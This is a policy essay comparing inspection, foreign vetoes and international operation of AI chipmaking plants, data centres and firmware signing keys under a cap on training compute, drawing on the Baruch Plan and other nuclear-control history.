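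The company then brings its encrypted files to a sealed part of the building with no outside connections. Review software searches the data for forbidden material, such as the genomes of dangerous viruses, and checks that the code would train the model the company described. Both governments read the review software first, because otherwise China could hide a program in it that copies the company's data, or the United States could hide one that always reports a pass. The chips' confidential-computing features, which keep data encrypted while a program works on it, let the reviewers see the result without seeing the data.

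Sometimes the software won't be able to decide, and people will have to look. Harack and colleagues suggest letting human assessors see only what the owner agrees to show them and answer each question only with yes or no. There is some precedent, since Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. But assessors will remember what they see, so they might be banned from working for any government or leading AI company for several years, and in the most sensitive cases they might have to live in isolation. The drug company may prefer to withdraw its job rather than let assessors examine it.

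If all three key holders approve, they sign a licence to use those exact files on 10,000 chips for 15 days. They have to renew it daily, so if China withholds its signature on the sixth day, the chips pause and the manager saves the work done so far. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the pause costs $480,000 a day. Daily renewal is frequent enough under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because even the whole site can do only 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP in a day. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the site could reach it in seven hours, so the key holders would have to renew every hour or so.

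After training, testers check the model for dangerous abilities. If all three key holders then sign, the company takes a copy home, and the data centre no longer has any control over it. It would be safer to keep the model on site and let the company send it questions. But the company would need China's continuing consent to use its own product, and I expect most companies would refuse.

The hardest rule to write may be the one for a key holder who doesn't answer. Counting silence as refusal would let China delay an American job for months without giving a reason, while counting it as consent could let a forbidden job through because a reviewer was busy. The agreement could treat silence as consent for smaller jobs and require all three signatures for jobs near the limit. Fear of retaliation would discourage arbitrary refusals as long as both countries have jobs in the queue. The same fear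 could lead them to approve each other's forbidden jobs, which is a good reason to give the manager a key.

Harack and colleagues also expect that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory on its own if there is a physical attack. This would protect secrets, but either side could use it to destroy a rival's computing job just before it finishes. A backup outside the building would save the work but create another copy that could be stolen. The agreement would probably need to define when a wipe is allowed and require a country that abuses the right to pay compensation.

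### Joint management and inspection compared

Suppose an ordinary company runs the same site, and 20 resident inspectors can read the code but can't stop anything. The estimates below assume that each inspector or employee costs $200,000 a year, and that joint management needs 150 extra staff and leaves the chips idle 5% more of the time.

| | Resident inspection | Joint management |
| --- | --- | --- |
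| Extra cost per year | $4 million | About $118 million |
| Time for the drug company's job | 15 days | 33 days |
| A forbidden run of 29 days on every chip | Finishes before governments respond, if they need 60 days | Doesn't start, or stops within a day |
| What rivals may learn | The code and records that inspectors read | Who wants to train what, and when; more if the review software leaks |

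At $2 per chip-hour, the site's computing time is worth about $1.75 billion a year, so joint management costs about 7% of that and inspection about 0.2%. Most of the difference comes from idle chips. A good manager could reduce the idle time by reviewing the next jobs while others run, but a political dispute that closed the site for a month would cost nearly $150 million.

It isn't obvious which arrangement exposes more secrets. Inspectors who read code every day will remember some of it, while well-designed review software reports only a pass or fail. But a joint site holds the secrets of many companies in one building, making it an attractive target for spies.

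The two countries could also combine the approaches by leaving the data centre with its national operator and requiring foreign signatures only for jobs above 10^24 FLOP. Most jobs would start without delay, and the company would keep its staff and customers. The other country could refuse a large run, and the arrangement would cost much less than joint management. But the operator would control the building, the maintenance and the network, and might find a way around the digital locks. Inspectors would have to check the locks often and make sure that a large job couldn't pass as many small ones.

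## Sorting the facilities of the AI chip chain

The verdicts below come from this reference's own use of the four tests, and a government with different assumptions could reach others. They assume that an agreement forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and that governments need 60 days to act after they learn of a violation. If inspectors notice a forbidden run within a day, the violator needs about 48,000 H100s to finish before anyone stops it. In this section, an amount matters if it would supply that many H100-equivalents, and the "largest" data centres are those that hold more than that.

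| Facility | Enough to matter? | Does it control supply? | Would inspectors catch misuse in time? | Would an international operator be safer? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV machine production | Yes, even one machine | Yes, but slowly | Yes, with months to spare | No, it would spread know-how | Inspection and joint export licences |
| Leading-edge fabs | Yes | Yes, outside China | Yes, if they also count memory and packaged chips | No | Resident inspection |
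| HBM plants | Yes | Yes, outside China | Yes | No | Inspection |
| Packaging plants | Yes | For one to three years | Yes, if they are always there | Little gain | Resident inspection |
| Finished chips in transit | Only very large consignments | No | Yes, with counts at both ends | No | Licensing and inspection |
| Largest data centres | Yes | Yes, at once | No | Yes, for large jobs | Foreign veto over large jobs; international management if the veto is easy to evade |
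| Ordinary data centres | Only in total | No | Yes | No | Licensing and inspection |
| Keys that authorise chip firmware | Yes, once enough chips depend on them | Yes, for those chips | No | Yes, if several parties must sign | International operation |

The stages that are hardest to replace are mostly the furthest from a forbidden training run. ASML has no competitor in EUV lithography, but a violation at its factory would take a long time to lead to a trained model. A data centre is much easier to replace, but it could start a forbidden training run within a day.

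### Lithography machines

ASML's monopoly is a reason to operate its factory internationally, but the time and equipment needed to use a diverted machine weaken that case. On the figures used earlier, one machine could print about 3 million H100 processors a year, more than 60 times the amount that matters. Someone who diverted one would first need a fab full of other equipment, several months to install and adjust the machine, and about three months to process the first wafers. They would then need memory, packaging and two months to train a model.

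That adds up to roughly a year. Inspectors should notice a missing machine much sooner, since ASML makes only about 65 a year and each weighs well over 100 tonnes. If inspectors visit monthly and governments take 60 days to respond, detection and response together take 90 days. A manager at the factory could prevent something that inspectors couldn't only if the interval fell from a year to about three months.

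A better argument for an international operator concerns the 2030s. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join an agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave. Chips are useful for only a few years, but a chip plant can keep producing them for much longer. Their draft therefore presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, but requires both the United States and China to consent to every transfer of AI chipmaking equipment. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither the chips nor the equipment.

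This is a sensible distinction, but it doesn't require anyone to take over ASML. Under a joint licence, each rival could stop a delivery without learning how to build the machine. An operator would be useful if the agreement had to cover how ASML's scarce machines are shared out, for instance because China had accepted limits in return for a promised number each year. Even then, a supply contract might be enough. An agreement meant to last less than two years could leave out lithography, since chipmakers could expand AI production for about that long with the machines they already own.

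### Fabs and memory plants

Inspectors would have difficulty accounting for every processor a fab makes. If the world's fabs print 10 million H100 processors a year, a theft of 48,000 would be 0.48% of output, which normal variations in yield could easily hide. But the thief would also need 240,000 memory stacks and a packaging line, and inspectors can count stacks and packaged chips much more easily than they can check a yield.

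International managers at a fab would spend most of their time on products unrelated to the agreement. Belfield and his co-authors estimated in 2024 that state-of-the-art AI chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips. AI chips take up a larger share of wafers than that, because an AI processor is many times the size of a phone processor and companies have bought many more of them since. Still, international managers at TSMC would have to decide how many processors phone makers and car makers get, and governments with electronics industries would lobby them over those decisions.

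The conclusion about fabs depends on AI chips continuing to need HBM. The American company Cerebras already sells a processor that can train models without it. Each of these processors fills a whole wafer, so inspectors could count them by counting wafers. A small processor that trained well without HBM would be a bigger problem. The fab's own accounts would then have to be accurate to about 0.5%, and if they weren't, there would be a good case for having international managers control how wafers and processors move through the plant.

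Governments could also ban new AI chips. The notes to the draft on the website If Anyone Builds It describe this as a fallback if monitoring and anti-smuggling measures prove unworkable. Inspectors would still have to check that the fabs made only other kinds of chip, but they wouldn't have to track each AI chip to its owner. The world would lose whatever useful work the new chips could have done.

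High-bandwidth memory (HBM) plants can stay under national control because memory stacks are several steps removed from a forbidden training run and inspectors can count them. But despite the market share of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, an agreement that covers only those three companies would no longer control the supply once CXMT or Huawei made enough good stacks for the violator's whole cluster. That would take only 250,000 stacks in a year, or 0.5% of the 50 million used in ten million H100s.

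### Packaging plants and chips in transit

Inspectors can start an exact count at a packaging plant, but monthly visits aren't enough. If one plant packages half of the 10 million H100s in a year, it finishes nearly 14,000 a day, so 48,000 could leave in three and a half days.

The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles is a partial model for inspecting chip packaging plants. Scher and colleagues note that it allowed inspectors to stay at the gates of former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and sometimes x-ray them, but couldn't go inside the factories. Unlike a missile, an accelerator fits in a bag, so inspectors would need to stand at the end of the packaging line as well as at the gate. Monthly visits could be enough for a plant that packaged fewer than about 32,500 H100s a month, if its country had few others like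 it.

An agreement that requires owners to declare every packaging line can give as clear a warning of a violation as an international monopoly would. The 1946 argument that a monopoly gives a clearer warning was stronger for uranium mines, because declaring a mine left doubts about what the government wanted the ore for. There is much less doubt about a declared packaging line, since inspectors know how many chips come out and where they go.

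After packaging, the chips go to server makers and data centres. At this stage they are much further from a forbidden use than the pure nuclear fuel that the UN Commission of 1946 wanted under international management. Someone who stole 5,000 H100s would need somewhere to run them, and would then need more than a year and a half to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Licences and chip counts at both ends should be enough for shipments of that size. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice of any transfer, approval before the chips move, and a chance for inspectors to watch. A single consignment of 48,000 H100-equivalents would need an international escort, but shippers could avoid this by dividing it.

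### Data centres

A data centre with 100,000 H100s can finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, and one with a million can finish in three. Inspectors could easily find either one, but the model might already exist by the time they reported the violation and governments met to discuss it.

The verdict for a 100,000-chip site would change if governments could reliably act within 28 days of a warning, perhaps by agreeing on penalties in advance. At a million chips they would have only about two days, and hardly any international body has ever made a serious decision that quickly. So someone on site or with a key to the chips would have to be able to refuse the job.

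This could mean a foreign veto over large jobs, rather than an international body running the whole building. If half of the world's 60 million H100-equivalents are in sites of 100,000 each, there are 300 such sites. At the costs estimated earlier, joint management of them would come to about $35 billion a year, and resident inspection to $1.2 billion. Most of the difference is the value of idle chips. The veto would leave the operator free to schedule all other jobs, so it should cost much closer to the lower figure.

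The veto depends on the digital locks that enforce it, and Coe and Vaynman's model gives a rough estimate of how secure they must be. As in the earlier illustration, suppose the deal is worth 20 to the operator's government, cheating costs 2, and a successful forbidden run is worth 100. Suppose also that other governments have a 50% chance of noticing a failed attempt. The operator's government is then better off cheating if the operator can get past the locks more than about 13% of the time. If a successful run is worth 300, that threshold drops to about 4%.

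Before signing an agreement, governments could hire a skilled team to attack the locks at a trial site and measure how often it succeeds. If more than about one in 25 attempts succeeded, I think international management would be worthwhile at the largest sites, because the manager would also control the building, the maintenance and the network.

Ordinary data centres need less oversight. Monthly visits are enough for sites with up to about 32,500 H100s, and resident inspectors would be enough for those with between 32,500 and 48,000. Resident inspectors are common in other industries. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant.

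The total number of chips a company has still matters, as the total did for small reactors in 1946. A company with ten sites of 5,000 chips each can use all 50,000 as one large data centre if the connections between the sites are good enough. Licences should therefore record who owns each site and how it connects to others. If developers learn to train across distant sites with little loss, the agreement should apply the veto to a company's combined chips, however small each site is.

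### The keys

Firmware is the basic software that controls a chip before any user's program runs. Modern chips can reject firmware that lacks the maker's digital signature. An agreement could use this to make AI chips require a licence before starting a large job. It would then have to protect both the keys that sign licences and the key that signs firmware, since anyone with the firmware key could issue a version that skips the licence check.

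Signing keys are the clearest case for international operation in the chip chain. A thief can copy a key without removing anything, so no inspector can prove that a secret copy doesn't exist. Anyone with a copy could start forbidden jobs within minutes on every chip that accepts the key's signature. The key store would also be cheap to operate, because it needs only a few guarded rooms, some specialised equipment and a small staff. Chip makers would dislike having to let foreigners read their firmware, but they could keep their designs and production methods to themselves.

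The operator shouldn't be a single office holding the whole key. "How to not build AGI", from the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, calls whoever authorises the chips a "governor". By default the governor would be the company that sells the chips, but Aguirre notes that there could be several governors, with chips requiring signatures from a minimum number of them. The four-out-of-five rule from the earlier example would suit this.

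Researchers disagree about whether today's chips are ready for this. Aguirre believes they already have the hardware for a first version, and points to phones that their makers can lock remotely after a theft. Scher and colleagues expect current chips to have weaknesses that would let owners get around remote monitoring. They rely on an estimate that good protection against a state that cheats secretly would take two to five years to develop, while less secure options could be ready in months. I think phones are a poor comparison, because a national intelligence agency is much better equipped to defeat a lock than most phone thieves are.

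The maker of a key might as well keep it until at least 48,000 H100-equivalents depend on it. Governments should have the international arrangement ready once the number goes above that.

### Changing the aim

Governments might have goals other than capping training, so the next table repeats the sorting for an agreement that only gives warning of large training runs and for one that keeps advanced AI away from terrorists and pariah states.

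| Facility | Warning | Cap at 10^26 FLOP | Denial to terrorists and pariah states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV machine production | No controls | Inspection and joint export licences | National export licences |
| Leading-edge fabs | No controls | Resident inspection | Checks on customers |
| HBM plants | No controls | Inspection | Checks on customers |
| Packaging plants | No controls | Resident inspection | Resident inspection |
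| Finished chips in transit | No controls | Licensing and inspection | Licensing, inspection and location checks |
| Largest data centres | Reporting, with some inspection | Foreign veto over large jobs | Checks on customers and on the security of model weights |
| Ordinary data centres | No controls | Licensing and inspection | The same checks as at the largest |
| Keys | Left with the makers | International operation | Left with the makers, with inspection of their security |

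Only the cap gives a reason for international operation. Under a warning agreement, a late or missing notice is a nuisance that governments can complain about afterwards, so reports and a few inspections at the largest data centres should be enough. That would change if one unannounced run could give its owner a lasting military advantage. Governments would then want to be able to stop the run, so a warning agreement would no longer be enough.

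Small numbers of chips matter more when the goal is denial. Even if inspectors could account for 99.99% of the world's 60 million H100-equivalents, which is better than anyone is likely to manage, 6,000 would still be missing. That is enough for 750 of the eight-chip servers that can run many public models. Chip controls can keep a pariah state from building a large cluster, but they probably can't keep a determined terrorist group from getting one server. Checking customers and protecting unreleased model weights matter more against such groups.

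Under a denial agreement, the chipmakers can keep the keys because the United States and China would share the same goal. Neither needs a veto over the other's chips to stop a terrorist group from using stolen ones. Importing countries might object to this arrangement. If Washington began using Nvidia's keys to win trade disputes, Brazil or India would have good reason to demand shared control of them.

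Lowering the cap also changes how the facilities are sorted. At 10^24 FLOP, the threshold falls from 48,000 H100s to about 480. Fairly small data centres would then need a foreign veto, and the world's chips could fill 125,000 sites of 480 chips each, too many for any international body to supervise. Chips in transit would also need an escort, since three or four of Nvidia's large GB200 racks would exceed the threshold.

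The draft by Scher and colleagues, which sets this lower cap, would reduce the number of sites. Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into declared facilities. They would register the location, type and number of the chips, and update the register at least every 90 days. Under one suggested rule, inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger building and connect to them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

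Fewer, larger sites are easier to watch and disable, but they also let a violator move faster. Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes two months with 480 H100s and seven hours with 100,000. Concentrating chips therefore makes an on-site veto more necessary and should not be treated as a substitute for one.

### How published proposals treat the same facilities

Most detailed plans would leave the chip chain with its present owners. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" made up of production quotas, tracking and locks on chips. The table compares this plan with three other plans.

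| Proposal | Chip plants and equipment | Finished chips | Data centres | Keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring from memory and processors to assembly; joint consent for equipment transfers | Tracking until installation | Monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Possible remote off-switch |
| Belfield | Random audits; export controls on equipment | Registry; sales of large quantities only to compliant states | Random audits | Several parties could approve frontier runs |
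| Keep the Future Human | Cooperation from a handful of companies | Hardware locks and location checks | National limits on training and running models | One or several governors |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Production quotas; tracking of key materials | Registry; checks on buyers | Limits on computing and on how chips connect | Licences that chips check offline |

Scher and colleagues come closest to the sorting above. They want inspection because they think tracking chips and verifying their use is feasible, and because it would let people keep using existing AI. They considered destroying all AI chips, which would give a longer warning of any violation because the violator would first have to rebuild the supply chain, but they weren't convinced that this justified the loss.

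Their arrangement for data centres is stricter than ordinary inspection. If the coalition's technical body can't verify what a site's chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. That comes close to a foreign veto, but neither the United States nor China could use it to switch off the other's chips, because each can veto the technical body's decisions and the council on which they sit acts only by consensus. A licence that expires unless both governments renew it would work better, because a disagreement would leave the chips off.

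Belfield wants inspection mostly to support export controls. He points out that each dual-use product covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip chain have between one and three. A registry of chips could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. He thinks random audits would probably catch diversion because a frontier training run needs so many chips. His argument is plausible for a cluster of 48,000 chips but much less so for one of 480.

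Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also start from denying access to chips. They compare AI chips to enriched uranium, but would leave them with national and private owners. They rely on the threat of sabotage between the great powers, each of which could disable a rival's largest data centre in an emergency. This avoids having to appoint a manager both sides trust, but each government must judge quickly and correctly what is happening inside the other's data centre.

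Aguirre proposes that each country enforce two caps. The first would limit the total computation behind a model's output, including training and use, to 10^27 FLOP. The second would limit the speed of any AI system to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s. He prefers national enforcement because, once governments set a limit, only a few large companies would need to cooperate in checking it. He concedes that inside a country this would look a lot like nationalising computation.

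The total cap is fairly easy to inspect, since a site would need about 480,000 H100s to break it within 61 days. But an operator breaks the speed limit as soon as too many chips work on one system, which leaves no warning time. Inspectors could only report the violation afterwards, so the speed limit needs locks on the chips or a manager on site.

Proposals for international operation come mainly from people who want one body to do all frontier development. The Multinational AGI Consortium would have run the only permitted laboratory, and *A Narrow Path*, another plan to prevent superintelligence, would channel frontier work through a single international entity. Aguirre endorses that plan alongside his own, but thinks it needs even more political will. The consortium and *A Narrow Path* would both internationalise the laboratory that uses the chips, but neither gives a strong reason for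 an international body to take over ASML or TSMC, which could accept inspection and go on supplying the laboratory.

American and Chinese experts have so far asked for much less. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants to let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang wants a ban on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. None of the reported measures covers chips, fabs or data centres, and neither government has publicly endorsed them.

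Leaving out the chip chain makes sense for these goals. Counting chips can't show whether a human approved a cyberattack, and the software that launched it may need few chips. The official dialogue that the two governments set up that month also leaves it out. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the dialogue as a confidence-building measure, with no enforcement or verification. Its incident channel works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon, according to The Straits Times.

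## How international operation can fail

Under this sorting, an international operator would hold the signing keys and, if national operators could evade a foreign veto, run the largest data centres. Even an operator this small may never start work, because one essential government can refuse to take part, as happened with the American plan of 1946.

### Refusal at the start

Baruch presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later, Gromyko proposed a treaty that would have banned atomic weapons. Its parties would have had three months to destroy their stocks, which only the United States had, and six months to pass laws punishing violators.

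The Commission approved the American principles on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union voted against the Commission's second report in September 1947. In May 1948 the Commission told the Security Council that it had reached an impasse, and in June the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the Commission's work.

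Speaking for the Soviet Union in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), Gromyko argued that control was meant to make countries obey a ban, so it made no sense until the ban existed. Opponents replied that a country could sign a ban and secretly break it. Gromyko said this was true of every treaty, and countries still signed them. In the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he had cited the ban on using poison gas in war, which countries had agreed to without inspectors.

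The two governments also disagreed about who should give up what first. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the new authority start with the world's raw materials while American bomb plants kept running. It reassured Americans that if the plan broke down during the transition, the plants would still be on their soil. Gromyko asked whether raw materials were more dangerous than the atomic bomb. He suspected that American companies would get hold of other countries' uranium while the United States kept its freedom of action. The Soviet Union proposed inspecting every nuclear fuel plant as soon as a treaty took effect, and agreed that inspection of mines could start at the same time. American delegates called the question of dates untimely.

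Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, thought the Soviet Union had reason to object to the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, quote his remark that its only two cards were American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress. The plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have left after the first stage with valuable information, having given up very little.

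Soviet officials saw international ownership as a cartel that American industrialists would run. Gromyko said his government would not put any branch of its economy under foreign control. In March 1947 he added that unlimited control would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs, according to *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a New Zealand press report in Papers Past.

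The Soviet alternative to the Baruch Plan, dated 11 June 1947, left mines and plants in national hands. An international commission would inspect them periodically, check their stocks, study production as far as it needed to, and investigate suspected violations. The Soviet position had changed considerably since July 1946, when Gromyko called the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. The United States objected that the commission would not own, manage or license anything. The Soviet proposal was much closer than the Baruch Plan to what the IAEA does today.

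The best-known dispute was over the veto. *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (Gromyko, 1946), sent to Moscow, includes a text in which Baruch asked the permanent members of the Security Council not to use their vetoes to protect violators. Gromyko told the Council that its permanent members had to agree on any sanctions, as the UN Charter required. He was willing to let the control body make some decisions by majority vote, including those about inspection. The remaining disagreement probably mattered little because, as Wallace pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the others could take whatever action they thought necessary, including war, without the Council's permission.

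Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted to keep their monopoly and thought it would last for years. By mid-1946, the American government had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda, while Soviet diplomats hoped to embarrass it and learn about its bomb programme. Any monitoring that satisfied the United States would also have shown it where to attack the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe think a deal might have been possible under very different conditions, such as rough military parity, which would have made an even exchange easier to find.

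Unequal rivals would have the same problem with AI chips. Suppose one country has 10 million H100-equivalents and the other has 1 million, and they place chips under joint keys in yearly stages. If each contributes 100,000 a year, after ten years the weaker country has none left under its sole control, while the stronger one still has 9 million. If each instead contributes 10% of its original stock a year, after five years they have 5 million and 500,000 left. The ratio is still 10 to 1, but the stronger country could fill more than 100 clusters of 48,000 chips and the weaker one only ten.

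A first stage in which only one side reveals or gives up something important is a sign that the talks may fail. Small, simultaneous steps that either side can reverse would reduce the risk, although no schedule treats two unequal countries equally by every measure. Expiring chip licences would avoid part of the veto dispute, because stopping a violator's chips would not require a vote.

### Seizure by the host

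*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that the authority couldn't defend its plants against the country they stood in, because any UN guard would be little more than a token. The consultants therefore wanted a "strategic balance", with plants and stockpiles spread among countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs. The seizure would be a clear warning, and the consultants thought the country would need at least another year to make enough weapons to affect a war.

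Leading-edge fabs are much too concentrated for this, since TSMC's are mostly in Taiwan. An attacker who took the island might get little use from the fabs, which would soon run short of Dutch spare parts and Japanese photoresist. The consultants worried mainly about what an aggressor would gain from a seizure, but in Taiwan's case governments also have to worry that other countries would lose most of their supply of new chips at once.

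TSMC is building fabs in Arizona, and in 2025 it expected them eventually to hold about 30% of its most advanced capacity. Taiwan would still have most of the rest, and the Arizona fabs would do nothing to balance the United States against China. To achieve that balance, an international body would have to build leading-edge fabs in China too, and give Chinese engineers the know-how that the United States is trying to withhold. Taiwan might also refuse to let more capacity move abroad, since many Taiwanese believe other countries would defend the island partly because of its fabs.

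ASML's factory is even harder to duplicate. But a Dutch government that seized it couldn't build new machines for long without parts from Germany and the United States. This dependence on foreign suppliers partly limits what a country could gain by seizure, as duplicate plants were meant to do in 1946.

A dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker with its headquarters in the Netherlands, shows how such dependence works. In September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block the company's decisions. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of the company's chips, and car makers soon ran short. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. China's response was effective, but much of the damage fell on car makers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

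Similar data centres would be easy to build in several countries, but this would give little protection against a host seizing the one on its territory. A host that seized 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Other countries could respond by starting the same run at their own sites, but that would be the race the agreement was meant to prevent. Zaidi and Dafoe note that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, while there is no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful.

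Licences that expire daily would protect a data centre better, because seized chips would stop working unless the host could break the locks. The keys would have to be kept in other countries. If the host starts refusing visas to foreign staff or demanding its own copies of the keys, the other members should assume a seizure is possible. They could choose a neutral host with few AI engineers, but a small country may be unable to protect the site from a larger one.

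### Leaks of know-how

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo, translating secret German centrifuge designs. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and reported him. The firm moved Khan to less sensitive work in 1975, but he left for Pakistan that December with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan was making weapons-grade uranium within about ten years, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

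Pakistan was never a partner in Urenco, and Khan worked for a subcontractor. The multinational arrangement still helped him, because the Germans shared their designs with the plant at Almelo and he was asked to translate them. An operator should therefore watch for people, including its suppliers' employees, who ask to see things their job doesn't require.

Secrets also leak by accident. The official American history of the bomb project, published in August 1945, mentioned an unexpected problem with the reactors at Hanford. The second edition left it out. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Soviet officials compared the two editions and noticed the deletion, and that this may have helped their own programme.

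Chip engineers carry much of their knowledge in their heads, and courts can only delay them from taking it to a rival. Liang Mong-song, a senior research manager at TSMC, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung. TSMC won a court order that kept him from working at Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, which began mass-producing a more advanced generation of chips two years later.

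The best remedy is to let the operator's staff learn as little as possible, as Eurodif did with its foreign partners. People who manage a key store, for example, don't need to know how to make a chip. If someone steals a key, the operator can replace it, provided the chips were built to accept a new key and reject the old one. Replacing the key doesn't undo any computation the thief has already run.

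### A partner shut out

Iran lent France about $1 billion in the 1970s to help build Eurodif's plant, and its indirect share entitled it to 10% of the output. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled most of Iran's nuclear programme and asked for its money back. It later revived the programme and wanted the uranium, but France refused to deliver it. Under a 1991 settlement, France repaid the loan with interest, and Iran kept its indirect share but had no right to any uranium. Iranian officials have since cited the dispute as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

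France had a reasonable case for withholding fuel, since Iran had stopped paying and cancelled its own orders. But a government deciding whether to rely on a foreign plant will mainly notice that Iran was a shareholder and never received any fuel. That gives the government a reason to build its own plant, which a multinational operator is supposed to prevent.

If members of a shared data centre were shutting out another member for political reasons, the warning sign would be that its jobs waited longer than similar jobs from other members. An agreement could entitle that member to computing time at a second site in another country and let an arbitrator order a refund. Neither remedy would help much if all the other members wanted to exclude it. The agreement also has to let members exclude one that has committed a real violation, and the violator will probably call its exclusion political.

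### Deadlock and capture

One member can stop a board that needs everyone's agreement from working. The World Trade Organization appoints its appeal judges by consensus. The United States began blocking appointments in 2017, and since December 2019 the appeal body has had too few judges to hear a case. A country that loses a trade dispute can now appeal and leave the case undecided.

Consensus becomes harder to reach as the board grows. If each member has an independent 5% chance of blocking an appointment, a board of three will make the appointment 86% of the time and a board of 20 only 36% of the time. Majority voting solves this problem, but makes it easier for one country and its allies to control the board. Gromyko thought a majority at the UN would vote as the United States told it to.

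A powerful member state can also use the staff for its own purposes. In 1999, reports emerged that American intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on Saddam Hussein's government, which had long accused the inspectors of spying. The Security Council replaced the inspection body that December, and inspectors didn't return to Iraq until late 2002.

For an AI operator, the warning signs would be unfilled posts, repeated temporary appointments, and staff who report to their home governments. The agreement should say what happens if the board doesn't decide. For example, an existing manager could stay for up to a year, while licences for large jobs expire as usual. Following Gromyko's distinction, the board could settle routine matters by majority and require unanimity only for a few decisions, such as changing the compute limit. But a country that benefits from a stalled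 board may be willing to let deadlines pass.

### Loss of technical pace

An operator with no competitors has less reason to replace old equipment. The American government supplied most of the non-communist world's enriched uranium until the 1970s, using gaseous diffusion. Urenco's centrifuges needed about a fiftieth as much electricity. The United States worked on centrifuges too, but cancelled its programme in 1985 to concentrate on lasers, which it abandoned in 1999. Its last diffusion plant closed in 2013, and the company that had run it filed for bankruptcy the next year.

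The American enrichers are only a partial guide to an international monopoly, because they changed too slowly even though they had competitors from the 1970s on. An operator with no competitors might be slower still. This could be a problem even in an agreement to slow down AI. If methods outside improve threefold a year, an operator two years behind needs nine times as many chips as a secret rival to train an equally capable model. Its staff may also fail to recognise new ways of hiding a computing job.

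The American text that Gromyko sent to Moscow tried to prevent this by making the authority responsible for staying at the forefront of atomic science. The authority would also have had the exclusive right to research destructive uses. An AI operator could pay outside researchers to attack its locks and compare its methods with their own, to measure how far behind it was. It might still struggle to hire good people, since AI companies can offer higher pay and newer machines.

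### Substitution

A state that won't depend on the operator can build its own supply chain, and outsiders tend to underestimate how fast. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and high-grade uranium it needed. In one war plan, American planners assumed that the American nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe report that many policymakers were so confident of the American lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests.

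Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior American science officials, had made a better forecast than Groves in September 1944, when they advised that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States couldn't keep a monopoly of raw materials. A good forecast was therefore possible, but people who wanted the monopoly to last had a reason to prefer Groves's.

Each quarter, China's domestic chip chain already produces more computing power than the 48,000 H100-equivalents used in the sorting. An operator that excluded Chinese plants and data centres would therefore fail this test from the start. Elsewhere, the members could watch for large orders of chipmaking equipment and unusual recruitment of engineers. Guaranteed supply would remove one motive for building a separate chain, but a government that wants independence for military reasons would still want its own.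 Governments may disagree for years about which motive a country has.

### Too much power in one place

Even an operator that avoided all these failures could be dangerous, because it would control so much computing power. Suppose it ran all 300 sites in the earlier example, each with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Whoever controlled it could complete 300 forbidden training runs of 10^26 FLOP each in 29 days. A corrupt director or a group of member states could use the resulting models against everyone else, and no other organisation would have comparable computing power to respond with.

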